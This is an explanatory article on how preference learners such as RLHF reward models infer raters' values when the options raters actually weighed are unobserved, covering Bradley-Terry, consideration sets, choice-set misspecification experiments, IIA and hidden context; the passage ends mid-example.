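# Inferring a rater's preferences when the options they weighed are not observed

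## What does a preference learner try to infer, and what can it not see?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program uses people's choices to estimate what they want. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and the program uses their choices to estimate how highly they value each kind of answer. The rater is the person who compares, scores, corrects or demonstrates outputs, and the learner is the algorithm or analyst that draws conclusions from this feedback.

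A preference learner typically works from records of a question, two answers and the rater's choice. These records don't include what the rater read, which alternatives came to mind or whether the order of the answers affected the choice. The learner has to assume something about each of these, and a wrong assumption leads to errors in the preferences it infers. Economists have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, because they often estimate consumers' tastes from purchases without knowing which products a shopper looked at.

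Companies still use human comparisons to build AI systems. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the tasks the company gives to workers from outside data platforms. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models, and that several lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A label made with AI can look exactly like one from a careful reader.

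### From comparisons to a trained system

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of preference data from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. The rater may have known the right name, or the longer answer may have looked more careful, and nobody can tell which from the label.

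The first step of RLHF is to collect many such comparisons. In the second step, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a score meant to represent how much people prefer it. They usually take an existing language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the third step, they train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A penalty keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, since it could otherwise drift towards answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

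*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard example of this recipe, InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from March 2022. Its developers first trained it to imitate answers that people had written. Lambert lists human feedback as one of three current methods for refining a language model, alongside imitation and reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards", where a program can check the result. Comparisons therefore matter most for qualities that no program can check, such as tone or tact. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons. That method assumes the same link between choices and scores, so it has the same blind spots.

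### The choice rule

To get from choices to values, a learner needs a preference model: an assumed rule that turns a rater's values into the probability of each choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a single rule can cover comparisons, demonstrations, physical corrections and even the act of switching a robot off. If a person chooses from a set of options C, the probability of choosing option c is

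P(c chosen from C) = exp(β·v(c)) / Σ exp(β·v(k)), where the sum runs over every option k in C.

Here v(c) is the value of option c to the rater, and β measures how reliably the rater picks what they value more. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at very high β they almost always choose the option they value most. A rater who follows this rule is called Boltzmann-rational.

The set C matters because every option in it adds to the denominator. If β = 1 and the three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, the rater picks the best one 67% of the time. Without the worst option, that figure rises to 73%, although the rater's values have not changed. A learner that assumes the wrong C will misinterpret these percentages.

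With only two options, A and B, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(β·v(A)) gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), with r = β·v.

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and which most reward models still use. In this model, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the gap between the two scores. Comparisons can reveal only such gaps, because adding 5 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same. They also cannot separate β from v, because a careful rater who sees a small difference in value and a careless rater who sees a large one can produce the same odds.

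### Menus, consideration sets and frames

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper buying peanuts. The shop stocks an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that watches the purchase and assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In bad cases, this kind of mistake can lead a learner to infer the opposite of the person's real preference.

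Four terms help to take the situation apart.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | The options available or displayed to the rater | Both packets on the shelf | Answers A and B on the rater's screen |
| Consideration set | The options the rater actually weighs before choosing, normally some or all of the menu | The flashy packet alone | Answer A alone, if the rater never scrolled down to B |
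| Assumed option set | The options from which the learner believes the rater chose | Both packets, in the robot's calculation | Both answers, in the formula used to fit the reward model |
| Frame | A feature of the presentation that can change the choice but not what the rater prefers | A treatment with "90% survival" or "10% mortality" | Which answer appears on the left |

People choose differently under the survival and mortality wordings, even though the two carry identical information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply this classic result to the rating of AI answers. Whether something counts as a frame is sometimes a matter of judgement. An answer's position on the screen is clearly a frame, but bullet points inside the answer are harder to classify, because a rater may sincerely find them useful.

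### Why the consideration set differs from the menu

The simplest reason is that raters leave text unread. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people to judge 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers, with three people on each pair. The text stayed blurred until the reader moved the mouse over it, so the researchers could record which words each person uncovered. Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, and the skipped words clustered towards the end. A rater could easily judge an answer without seeing a serious error in its last paragraph.

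Skipping part of an answer does not prove that a rater chose wrongly, because a reader may see within two sentences that an answer is hopeless. Raters who agreed with each other had covered 58% of the words on average, nearly the same as the 57% for raters who disagreed. Reading through a moving window is also slower and less natural than ordinary reading.

Raters may also fail to consider an option because they are unaware of it. *An Inattention Model for Traveler Behavior with e-Coupons* (2019) describes choice under limited attention in three stages: a person is aware of some of the options, narrows these down to a consideration set, and chooses from what remains. In AI training, unawareness matters most when raters write demonstrations themselves. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a choice from everything the person could have demonstrated, but a rater can only choose among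 the answers they can think of.

Fatigue and time pressure shrink the set further. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models a rater who weighs the benefit of a better-informed choice against the effort of getting the information. Length, fluency and layout take almost no effort to check, but a subtle factual error may take several minutes to find, so a tired rater has good reason not to look for it.

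Sometimes somebody knows the set of options, but it is missing from the data. Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, mention researchers who study college enrolment without knowing which colleges admitted each student. In their own data on car insurance, more than three in four households chose deductibles (the part of a claim the customer pays) that the model could explain only if the household had chosen from less than the full range. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019), in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*, studied purchases of breakfast cereal and found that ignoring the problem can bias the estimated preferences. Shoppers and policyholders choose from more options than most raters do, so these figures do not apply directly to AI feedback.

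A rater may also weigh an option that is not on the menu. Economists usually define the consideration set as a part of the menu, but feedback on AI systems calls for a looser definition. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations, and so interpret a punishment as a comparison in which the person preferred the behaviour they had expected to the behaviour they got. Similarly, a rater may give a chatbot's decent answer a thumbs-down because they imagined a better one. A learner that treats the thumbs-down as a judgment of the answer alone will mark a decent answer as bad.

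### One result, several explanations

Suppose 100 raters each compare the same two answers, and 70 of them choose A. A learner that uses the Bradley-Terry model and assumes every rater weighed both answers computes a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A.

Random error could produce this 70–30 split if all 100 raters lean slightly towards A and each would pick it about seven times in ten. Disagreement between raters could also produce it, if 70 people firmly prefer A, 30 firmly prefer B, and they never choose by mistake. A third possibility is a systematic dependence on the frame, where every rater picks the answer on the left and A was on the left 70 times. In that case, we would learn nothing about either answer from the result.

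Random error averages out as comparisons accumulate, but disagreement between raters remains, and a single score of 0.85 then describes a population in which nobody holds that middling view. Adding raters also does not remove the effect of an answer's position unless someone varies the position. Even then, raters who always pick the left-hand answer would split evenly between A and B, and the learner would record a tie.

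Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn. They object to treating variation that depends on wording or order as a weak preference too. In two feedback datasets, they found that inconsistency was skewed in particular directions and did not cancel out. Ordinary agreement statistics do not distinguish between these two kinds of variation. In the mouse-tracking study, agreement between raters was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which could result from any mixture of slips, differing tastes and unread text.

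Limited attention can also reverse the inferred preference. Suppose all 100 raters would prefer B after reading both answers, but 70 read only A and choose it. The other 30 read both and choose B. The record again holds 70 choices for A and 30 for B, so the learner computes the same gap of 0.85 in favor of A, even though every rater would choose B if they had read both. Barseghyan and colleagues note that a choice reveals nothing about preference when the person considered only one option.

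### Point and partial identification

More raters would not help the learner tell the two explanations apart, because both fit 7,000 out of 10,000 choosing A as well as they fit 70 out of 100. Econometricians call this an identification problem, and Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, distinguishes it from the uncertainty of a small sample. The 70% figure has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points with 100 raters and about half a point with 10,000. The identification problem would remain even if the learner had the exact percentages for the whole population. Two explanations that predict the same percentages are observationally equivalent, and the learner needs an assumption or a different kind of data to choose between them.

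Point identification means the data and the assumptions together leave exactly one possible answer. In the example, the gap can only be 0.85 because we make two strong assumptions, that the Bradley-Terry model holds and that everyone weighed both answers.

Partial identification means that the data and assumptions narrow the answer to a range. Suppose at most 20 of the 100 raters read only one answer, and everyone who read both chose the one they preferred. Up to 20 of the 70 votes for A might then come from people who would have preferred B, which leaves at least 50 who prefer A. Up to 20 of the 30 votes for B might come from people who never read A but would have preferred it, so as many as 90 could prefer A. If everyone had read both answers, the score gap would have been between 0 and about 2.2. If more than 20 raters may have read only one answer, the data don't determine which answer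 the majority prefers. If 70 or more may have done so, any number from 0 to 100 could prefer A.

Barseghyan and colleagues take a similar approach. Their main assumption is that everyone weighs at least some known number of options, two or more. On a menu of two answers, this means assuming that everyone weighed both, which is what is in doubt. They note that one can instead cap the share of people who weighed only one option, as the example does with its limit of 20.

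Xing gives a general model of the problem for pairwise comparisons, in which the log-odds of choosing A over B equal η + β·Δ. Here Δ is how much more the rater would value A than B after full deliberation, β is the attention the rater gives this pair, and η is a pull towards one answer for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its position. Observed log-odds of 0.85 could come from a modest difference seen clearly (Δ = 0.85, β = 1, η = 0), a difference ten times as large that raters barely notice (Δ = 8.5, β = 0.1, η = 0), or an advantage for B outweighed by a strong pull towards A (Δ = −1, β = 1, η = 1.85). Xing distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden", but a Bradley-Terry learner treats both as small differences in value.

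Xing also proved that any proposed values and attention levels can reproduce the observed percentages exactly if η can be chosen freely for each pair. If a researcher can justify setting η to zero, A must be the better answer, because attention cannot be negative, but its advantage could still be any positive number.

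## What happens when the learner assumes the wrong set of options?

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the learner's data includes both options. Much other feedback records only what the person chose. For example, a person who guides a robot arm through a task shows one movement out of a great many, and the learner has to make an assumption about which other movements the person could have shown.

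### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon and colleagues call their general framework reward-rational implicit choice, "implicit" because the options are often not stated. A designer who uses it has to specify the assumed option set C and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour. For example, pressing an off switch has no score of its own, but ψ maps it to the robot standing still for the rest of the task, which the learner can compare with what the robot was about to do.

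The learner begins with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function r it considers possible. (A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour.) After seeing the person choose c, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(r given c) ∝ P(r) · exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(k))), where the sum runs over every option k in C.

The fraction is the Boltzmann choice rule. A reward function becomes more probable when it makes the person's choice likely compared with the other options in C, so the learner's assumed set affects every update.

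Only comparisons come with an explicit set of options. The learner has to guess the set behind a demonstration, a scoring rule that an engineer wrote, or the state in which people left a room. It also has to guess for a physical correction, where the set is every push the person could have given, and for a spoken instruction, where the set is everything they might have said. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by standing still, but someone who wanted that would have told it to stand still. The learner can only work this out by considering the instruction the person didn't give. The guess is easy for an off switch, because the person could either press it or do nothing.

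Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner may assume the wrong implicit set and so infer a worse reward function. Researchers still use the framework. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a demonstration as a choice from all possible trajectories (complete courses of behaviour). *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats each step of a demonstration as a choice from all available actions. Both papers assume that the person could have done anything the robot can do.

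### The peanut purchase in numbers

The peanut shopper noticed only the expensive, flashy packet and bought it. Suppose the robot assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the hypothesis that the shopper likes flashy packaging and 0.5 to the hypothesis that the shopper likes value for money. Under each hypothesis the preferred packet is worth 1 more than the other, and β is 2.

If the robot assumes that the shopper weighed both packets, a lover of flashy packaging would buy the flashy one with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88. A lover of value would buy it by mistake with probability 0.12. The robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packaging therefore rises from 0.5 to

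(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88.

The correct set holds only the flashy packet, so both kinds of shopper would buy it with probability 1. The purchase gives no information about which kind of shopper made it, so a learner who assumes this set keeps its belief at 0.5.

More data makes the error worse. If the shopper overlooks the dull packet again next week, the robot's belief rises to 0.98, and a third purchase takes it above 0.99. The robot counts each purchase as fresh evidence, although all three result from the same oversight.

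The same thing can happen when a person doesn't look far enough ahead. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated a short-sighted person who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to see. A learner that assumes the person weighed both rewards will conclude that the distant one can't be worth much more.

### Five kinds of error

Freedman and colleagues classified these mistakes by two criteria. The first is whether the assumed set leaves options out, adds options, or does both. The second is whether the person had access to the option they truly prefer among all those in either set. The letter A means that this option is in both sets, and B means that it is only in the learner's.

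| Class | Assumed option set | Best option | Example with peanuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out options the shopper weighed | In both sets | The robot forgets a packet that the shopper rejected |
| A2 | Adds options the shopper did not weigh | In both sets | The robot adds a packet that the shopper missed and would have rejected |
| A3 | Does both | In both sets | The robot forgets one inferior packet and adds another |
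| B2 | Adds options the shopper did not weigh | Only in the assumed set | The robot adds a packet that the shopper missed and would have preferred |
| B3 | Does both | Only in the assumed set | The robot adds the packet the shopper would have preferred and forgets one they rejected |

There is no B1, because an assumed set that only leaves out some of the person's options cannot contain a best option that the person lacked. Freedman and colleagues also exclude cases where the person chooses something outside the assumed set. In those cases, the learner would observe a choice that its assumptions ruled out, and could fall back on a safe default behaviour.

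The original peanut story belongs to B2 if the shopper would have preferred the cheap packet and to A2 if the shopper really does like flashy packaging, even though the purchase and the two sets are the same in both cases. A learner cannot tell in advance which class the story belongs to, because that depends on the preference the learner is trying to infer.

### The gridworld experiments

To measure the effect of assuming the wrong options, Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four gridworlds, which are simple maps of 20 by 20 squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal in the bottom right. Some squares contain lava, in varying amounts. The true reward function is a weighted sum of the lava encountered, a bonus of 2 for reaching the goal, and a penalty for every move. The robot is given the bonus but has to infer the other two weights from one demonstration.

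For each map, the researchers collected every path that would be best under at least one possible reward function. From these paths they drew six random pairs of sets per class, for 24 trials per class. In each pair, one set held the simulated person's real options and the other held the options the robot assumed they had. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in their own set. The researchers then computed a correct belief from the real set and a mistaken one from the assumed set, and let a robot act on each.

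They used two measures, entropy change and regret. Entropy measures how spread out a belief is, and entropy change is the entropy of the correct belief minus that of the mistaken one. A positive value means that the wrong set made the robot overconfident. Regret is the true reward earned by a robot with the correct belief minus that earned by a robot with the mistaken belief. It can be negative because a wrong assumption sometimes pushes the robot towards the truth by luck.

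| Class | Effect on confidence | Mean regret | Standard deviation of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Overconfident (mean entropy change +0.256) | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Underconfident (mean entropy change −0.256) | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Mostly overconfident | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Mostly underconfident | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 | No clear direction | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often left the robot's behaviour no worse. The B3 average comes from a few trials with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, more than twelve times the bonus for reaching the goal, and without it the average would fall by half, to about 1.1. With 24 trials, the standard error of the B3 mean is about 1.3, so the experiment shows that B3 errors can be catastrophic but gives only a rough estimate of their average regret.

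Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that random sets are also unlike the sets real people consider, so they built a fifth gridworld around the plausible human habit of treating a "goal" as the place where a path ends. The simulated person considered only paths that finish at the goal, and the best of these was long and crossed lava. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had also considered a path that avoids all the lava but never reaches the goal. Wrongly including this single path produced a B2 error, as defined above. The robot's belief became less certain than it should have been (an entropy change of −0.614), and its regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

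### How feedback can teach the opposite of the truth

Suppose a person hates lava but can think of only two paths, one that crosses 9 squares of lava and one that crosses 10. They demonstrate the first to a robot, which assumes that they chose from paths with 9, 3 and 1 squares of lava. The demonstrated path crosses the most lava in that set, so the robot concludes that the person loves lava.

Suppose each square of lava is worth −1 to a lava-hater and +1 to a lava-lover, with β = 0.5 and equal priors. If the robot assumed the correct set of options, it would assign probability 0.62 to the person hating lava, but because it assumes the wrong set, it assigns probability 0.99 to the person loving it.

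This is a B3 error, because the robot has added better paths and left out the worse path that the person rejected. Freedman and colleagues argue that the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set only in B3. In B2, the assumed set still contains everything the person rejected, so it includes something worse than the chosen path. But their argument requires the person to have had at least two options. The peanut shopper had only one, the flashy packet. If the shopper likes value, that packet is the worst item in the robot's set, so B2 can also reverse a preference completely.

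Including a rejected option in the set may also do little to prevent a wrong inference. If we put the 10-square path back into the robot's set, the error becomes B2, but the robot's belief that the person loves lava only falls from 0.99 to 0.97, because the two better paths that the person never thought of outweigh the slightly worse one they rejected. In Freedman and colleagues' milder B2 example, the robot correctly learned that lava is bad but wrongly learned that long paths are good, because its assumed set included shorter paths with the same amount of lava.

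### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why A1 and A2 have exactly opposite averages. Suppose that we draw the person's set and the assumed set at random, that any pair of sets is as likely as the same pair with the roles swapped, and that the person would give the same feedback from either set. Then the expected regret is zero.

The proof is short. Call the two sets X and Y, and let c be the option that the person would choose from either. Let R(S, c) be the true reward the robot earns after interpreting c as a choice from set S. If the person's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, then

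Regret(X, Y) = R(X, c) − R(Y, c).

If we swap the roles, so that the real set is Y and the robot assumes X, then

Regret(Y, X) = R(Y, c) − R(X, c) = −Regret(X, Y).

Each pair is as likely as its swap, so the gains and losses cancel on average.

Swapping the true and assumed option sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error, so those two classes mirror each other. The same swap turns an A3 error into another A3 error, so A3 errors should average zero by themselves. Their measured mean of −0.001 is consistent with this.

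The proof depends on the person choosing c both times. In the A classes, a person who always picks the best option does this, because both sets contain that option. The peanut shopper doesn't, because they take the flashy packet when they see only that one and the cheap packet when they see both. The swapped case can't compensate for this, since the shopper would then choose a packet that the robot had thought unavailable, and the study leaves such cases out. The assumption also fails for people who sometimes choose badly. Adding options gives them more ways to make a mistake, so their choice can change even when the best option stays the same.

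The other condition, that swapped pairs are equally likely, is doubtful outside a simulation. Designers usually assume that people could have done anything the robot can do, but real people overlook options. Errors of addition should therefore be much more common than errors of omission, so the omissions would be too few to cancel them.

### Is it safer to assume a large set?

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options. A large set rarely leaves out anything the person weighed, so the disastrous B3 errors become less likely. A2 errors become more likely, but they say these tend to help.

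The evidence for that last claim is thin, since the average benefit in A2 was 0.04 with a standard error of about 0.10. Assuming a large set also makes B2 errors more likely whenever the person may have missed the best option, and those errors did harm on average. In the peanut case, the learner's only mistake is assuming the larger set. Assuming a larger set also removes a warning sign, because a learner that assumes every option was possible will never observe a choice it had ruled out.

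Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for the opposite policy. Their example is a user who steers a robot arm with a joystick to teach it to carry coffee. The user wants to keep the cup upright, but the controls are so awkward that their best attempt spills most of the coffee. A robot that assumes the user could have shown any movement concludes that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that if a person always picks their best available option, a learner that assumes too large a set of options can become certain of the wrong reward function. If the set is too small, at worst the learner learns nothing. This happens when the set contains only the observed demonstration, which then fits every reward function equally well.

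The two papers' results also differ on confidence. Jonnavittula and Losey's proof implies that assuming too large a set of options makes the learner overconfident, whereas Freedman and colleagues measured underconfidence in A2. The difference can come from the choice rule. If people never make mistakes, each added option can only rule out reward functions, but if they sometimes do, an added option can weaken the evidence. Suppose the robot is 88% sure of the true preference after seeing someone choose c over a. It then adds b to the options it assumes the person considered. The true preference ranks b just below c (a gap of 0.1, with β = 2), while the rival hypothesis ranks it far below c (a gap of 1). A person with the true preference might easily have picked b, so their choice of c is weaker evidence for that preference, and the robot's confidence falls to 81%.

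Assuming a small set of options can cause problems when people make mistakes. The A1 errors in the gridworlds left the robot overconfident, and some reduced its reward. Economists have found a similar problem in surveys that let people choose a hypothetical product or "no purchase". Someone who declines may have a real alternative in mind that the analyst left out. *The effect of consumers' real-world choice sets on inferences* reports that overlooking such alternatives can noticeably bias estimates of how much the products would benefit people.

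A designer needs some idea of what limited the person's options. If the person probably saw the best option and rejected several others, a large set is a reasonable guess. If they could not see or perform the best option, a learner that assumes a large set mistakes their limits for preferences.

People teaching a robot rarely demonstrate bad behaviour on purpose, so waiting to see everything a person can do is an unreliable way to learn their options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can either tilt a cup or turn it over, and chooses fairly reliably (β = 5), the chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

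### Tests with people

Freedman and colleagues used no human participants, but Jonnavittula and Losey ran a study with ten students at Virginia Tech. The students used a joystick to teach a robot arm to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle, stack a marker precisely and carry a cup of coffee. The researchers made each task hard to demonstrate well, for instance by linking the arm's sideways movement to its rotation, so the cup tilted as it moved.

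In one study, students demonstrated movements with a joystick, and three learners estimated the students' reward functions from those demonstrations. The first learner assumed that the students could have shown any movement. The second compared each demonstration only with slightly noisier versions of itself. The third, the researchers' own method, also compared it with simpler versions, which a user could produce with fewer or steadier joystick commands. This method estimated the true reward functions more accurately than the other two and had lower regret, and the students rated it higher.

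This is good evidence that a large set can mislead a learner when people physically can't show what they want. It is weaker evidence about which policy is better in general, because the researchers chose tasks in which people couldn't perform the best behaviour. The same method could work badly for a skilled user who tilted the cup on purpose, since it compares their movement mainly with clumsier ones. The study also differs from the peanut shopper's case because it limited what people could do, not what they noticed.

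Two other studies with people tested wrong models of human behaviour but did not vary the option set. In one, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) collected demonstrations from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed. The learner's error about the reward shrank steadily as its model was changed from a near-perfect player towards the real players. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also proved that, under a smoothness condition on how choices respond to the reward, the expected squared error is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed and actual behaviour, measured by how poorly the model predicts what people do.

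That result is reassuring when the model is nearly right, but the model can be very wrong if it includes an option the person never noticed. For a shopper who likes value and never notices the cheap packet, the robot's model gives a probability of 0.12 to a choice the shopper makes every time. On Hong and colleagues' measure, the gap between the model and the shopper's behavior is ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, but it would be zero if the robot knew what the shopper had noticed.

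A learner can also estimate β from a person's past choices, and so give less weight to erratic choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this with seven people who gave comparisons and demonstrations in a gridworld. Estimating β improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations, which were harder to give because the controls were slippery. It mattered less for comparisons, where people chose almost perfectly. In the peanut example, lowering β from 2 to 0.5 would reduce the probability the robot assigns to its mistaken conclusion from 0.88 to 0.62. The robot would still treat that conclusion as more likely than not, and repeated purchases would raise the probability again.

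Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, avoid listing every possible behaviour, mainly because the list is too long to compute with. Their method assumes only that a good demonstration is better than what the robot does at any point in training. It outperformed two existing methods when feedback was limited, although the feedback was computer-generated. This narrower assumption is still wrong if the robot becomes better at the task than its teacher, and the method will then continue to rank the teacher's worse demonstration above the robot's own behaviour.

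## Does showing raters exactly two answers solve the problem?

When a rater compares two chatbot answers, the learner avoids the guess about the rater's options that misled the robot in the gridworlds. The training record contains both answers, so the denominator of the choice rule has just two known terms.

A proof also supports using pairs. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates an earlier result about a Boltzmann-rational rater who sees everything that matters. With unlimited comparisons from such a rater, a learner that knows β can work out the differences in value between all the options, and therefore which is best.

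The proof covers a single rater who has one set of values and has taken in both options. Recording which options were shown does not make these conditions hold.

### What the record of a pair leaves out

The record does not show how much of each answer the rater read. In the earlier example where 70 of 100 raters chose A, unread text was enough to reverse the inferred preference, even though the raters were shown both answers. Economists can sometimes detect inattention by removing an option and checking whether choices change, but removing one of two answers leaves the rater with no choice to make.

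The record also omits which qualities the rater weighed. If A is more accurate and B is kinder, a vote for A could come from someone who cares more about accuracy or from someone who never thought about tone. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) examines a single person whose priorities conflict and shows that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify some combinations of priorities. In its simulations, learning was much faster when people could report that they were undecided instead of having to pick a winner.

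Finally, raters may apply different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful and honest answer for half of the comparisons and the less harmful answer for the other half. If someone asks which tools they need to cut down a stop sign, a refusal loses under the first standard and wins under the second. A developer who merges the two halves trains on labels that no longer show which standard applied. Raters can also interpret the same instructions differently, in which case nobody has a record of the standard they used.

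### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Larger menus would collect more information per question, but they need an assumption that pairs can avoid, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Under IIA, adding a third option doesn't change the odds between the first two. The Boltzmann choice rule has this property because the two options' probabilities share a denominator, which cancels out and leaves odds that depend only on their own values.

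*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows why independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is implausible for text. Suppose half of all people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, and they choose between the words "dog" and "cat". Each word gets 50% of the choices. If we then add "feline", and cat lovers don't mind which of their two words they pick, IIA implies that each of the three words will get a third. But dog lovers have no reason to switch, so "dog" should keep its 50%, and "cat" and "feline" should get 25% each.

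To test the effect on a reward model, Xu and colleagues collected answers to one question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", from two OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly and GPT-4 more informatively. GPT-4 also simulated the raters. The researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted to learn more in 70% of cases, and as someone who wanted a concise answer in the other 30%. The simulated raters chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

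After training on 800 menus of two answers, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. After training on 800 menus of four, it picked the preferred answer less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

Under IIA, equally good answers get equal shares of the choices, so three GPT-4 answers out of four should get 75% even if they are no better than the GPT-3.5 answer. They got only 70%, so the learner scores them slightly lower. The raters who wanted information split their votes among the three GPT-4 answers, so each won only about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 answer won 30%. This gives a score gap of ln(0.30/0.233), or about 0.25, in favour of GPT-3.5.

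The error gets worse as the original chatbot gets better at producing what most people want, because more of the answers on the menu are then of the popular kind. Xu and colleagues proved this for a population with two tastes. Their formula can be applied to a chatbot that gives the popular kind of answer 80% of the time, with raters choosing from menus of four. If fewer than about 66% of people prefer the popular kind, training on enough data makes that chatbot produce only the unpopular kind.

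No humans took part in the experiment, and the researchers chose the three-to-one mix. But the same arithmetic applies to any raters who treat the three longer answers as interchangeable.

The standard RLHF recipe and direct preference optimisation fail in this way only with menus of three or more. A less common method called inclusive learning fails even with pairs. It aims to make a chatbot give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer an idea that has 100. From pairs, the method learns that each wording of the more popular idea should be 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. The total probabilities of the two ideas are then in the ratio 15 to 100, so the chatbot expresses the more popular idea 13% of the time instead of 60%. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since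 there are more ways to word them.

Developers who move beyond pairs still often assume IIA. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) adapts preference training to larger menus, and one of its two main examples is the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley-Terry to many options and keeps the assumption. Replacing people with AI raters may not help either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that adding a plainly inferior option routinely changed the odds of several language models choosing one original option over another, which IIA rules out.

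### Hidden context and the Borda count

Showing raters two answers at a time prevents vote-splitting within a menu, but the comparisons don't show why raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the standard they applied or a passing lapse of judgement. The value of answer a then also depends on a hidden variable z, but the learner receives only p(a, c), the share of raters who choose a over c, pooled across all values of z.

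A Bradley-Terry learner has to summarise this mixture with one score, r(a), for each answer. Suppose it has unlimited data, sees every pair equally often and can give each answer any score. At the scores that fit best, no small change to r(a) can improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), where both sums run over every other answer c and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

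The left side is the average number of rivals that answer a would beat under the model if it met each of them once. The right side is the average number it actually beats. The learner therefore matches each answer's total wins, even when it cannot match the win rate in every pair.

Adding ½ to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, makes the left side f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(c)) over all answers c, including a. This function is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score. Dividing an answer's wins by its number of rivals gives its Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer it to another answer. The name comes from an eighteenth-century voting rule associated with Jean-Charles de Borda.

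Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues contributed the link to hidden context and showed that the ranking by Borda count can differ from the ranking by average utility (the average value of an answer to the people it affects).

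Their example is a chatbot that advises school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the customers come from high-income families and find the information a small nuisance, worth 1 less to them than other content. The remaining 20% have low incomes, and to them it is worth 10 more. Its average advantage is

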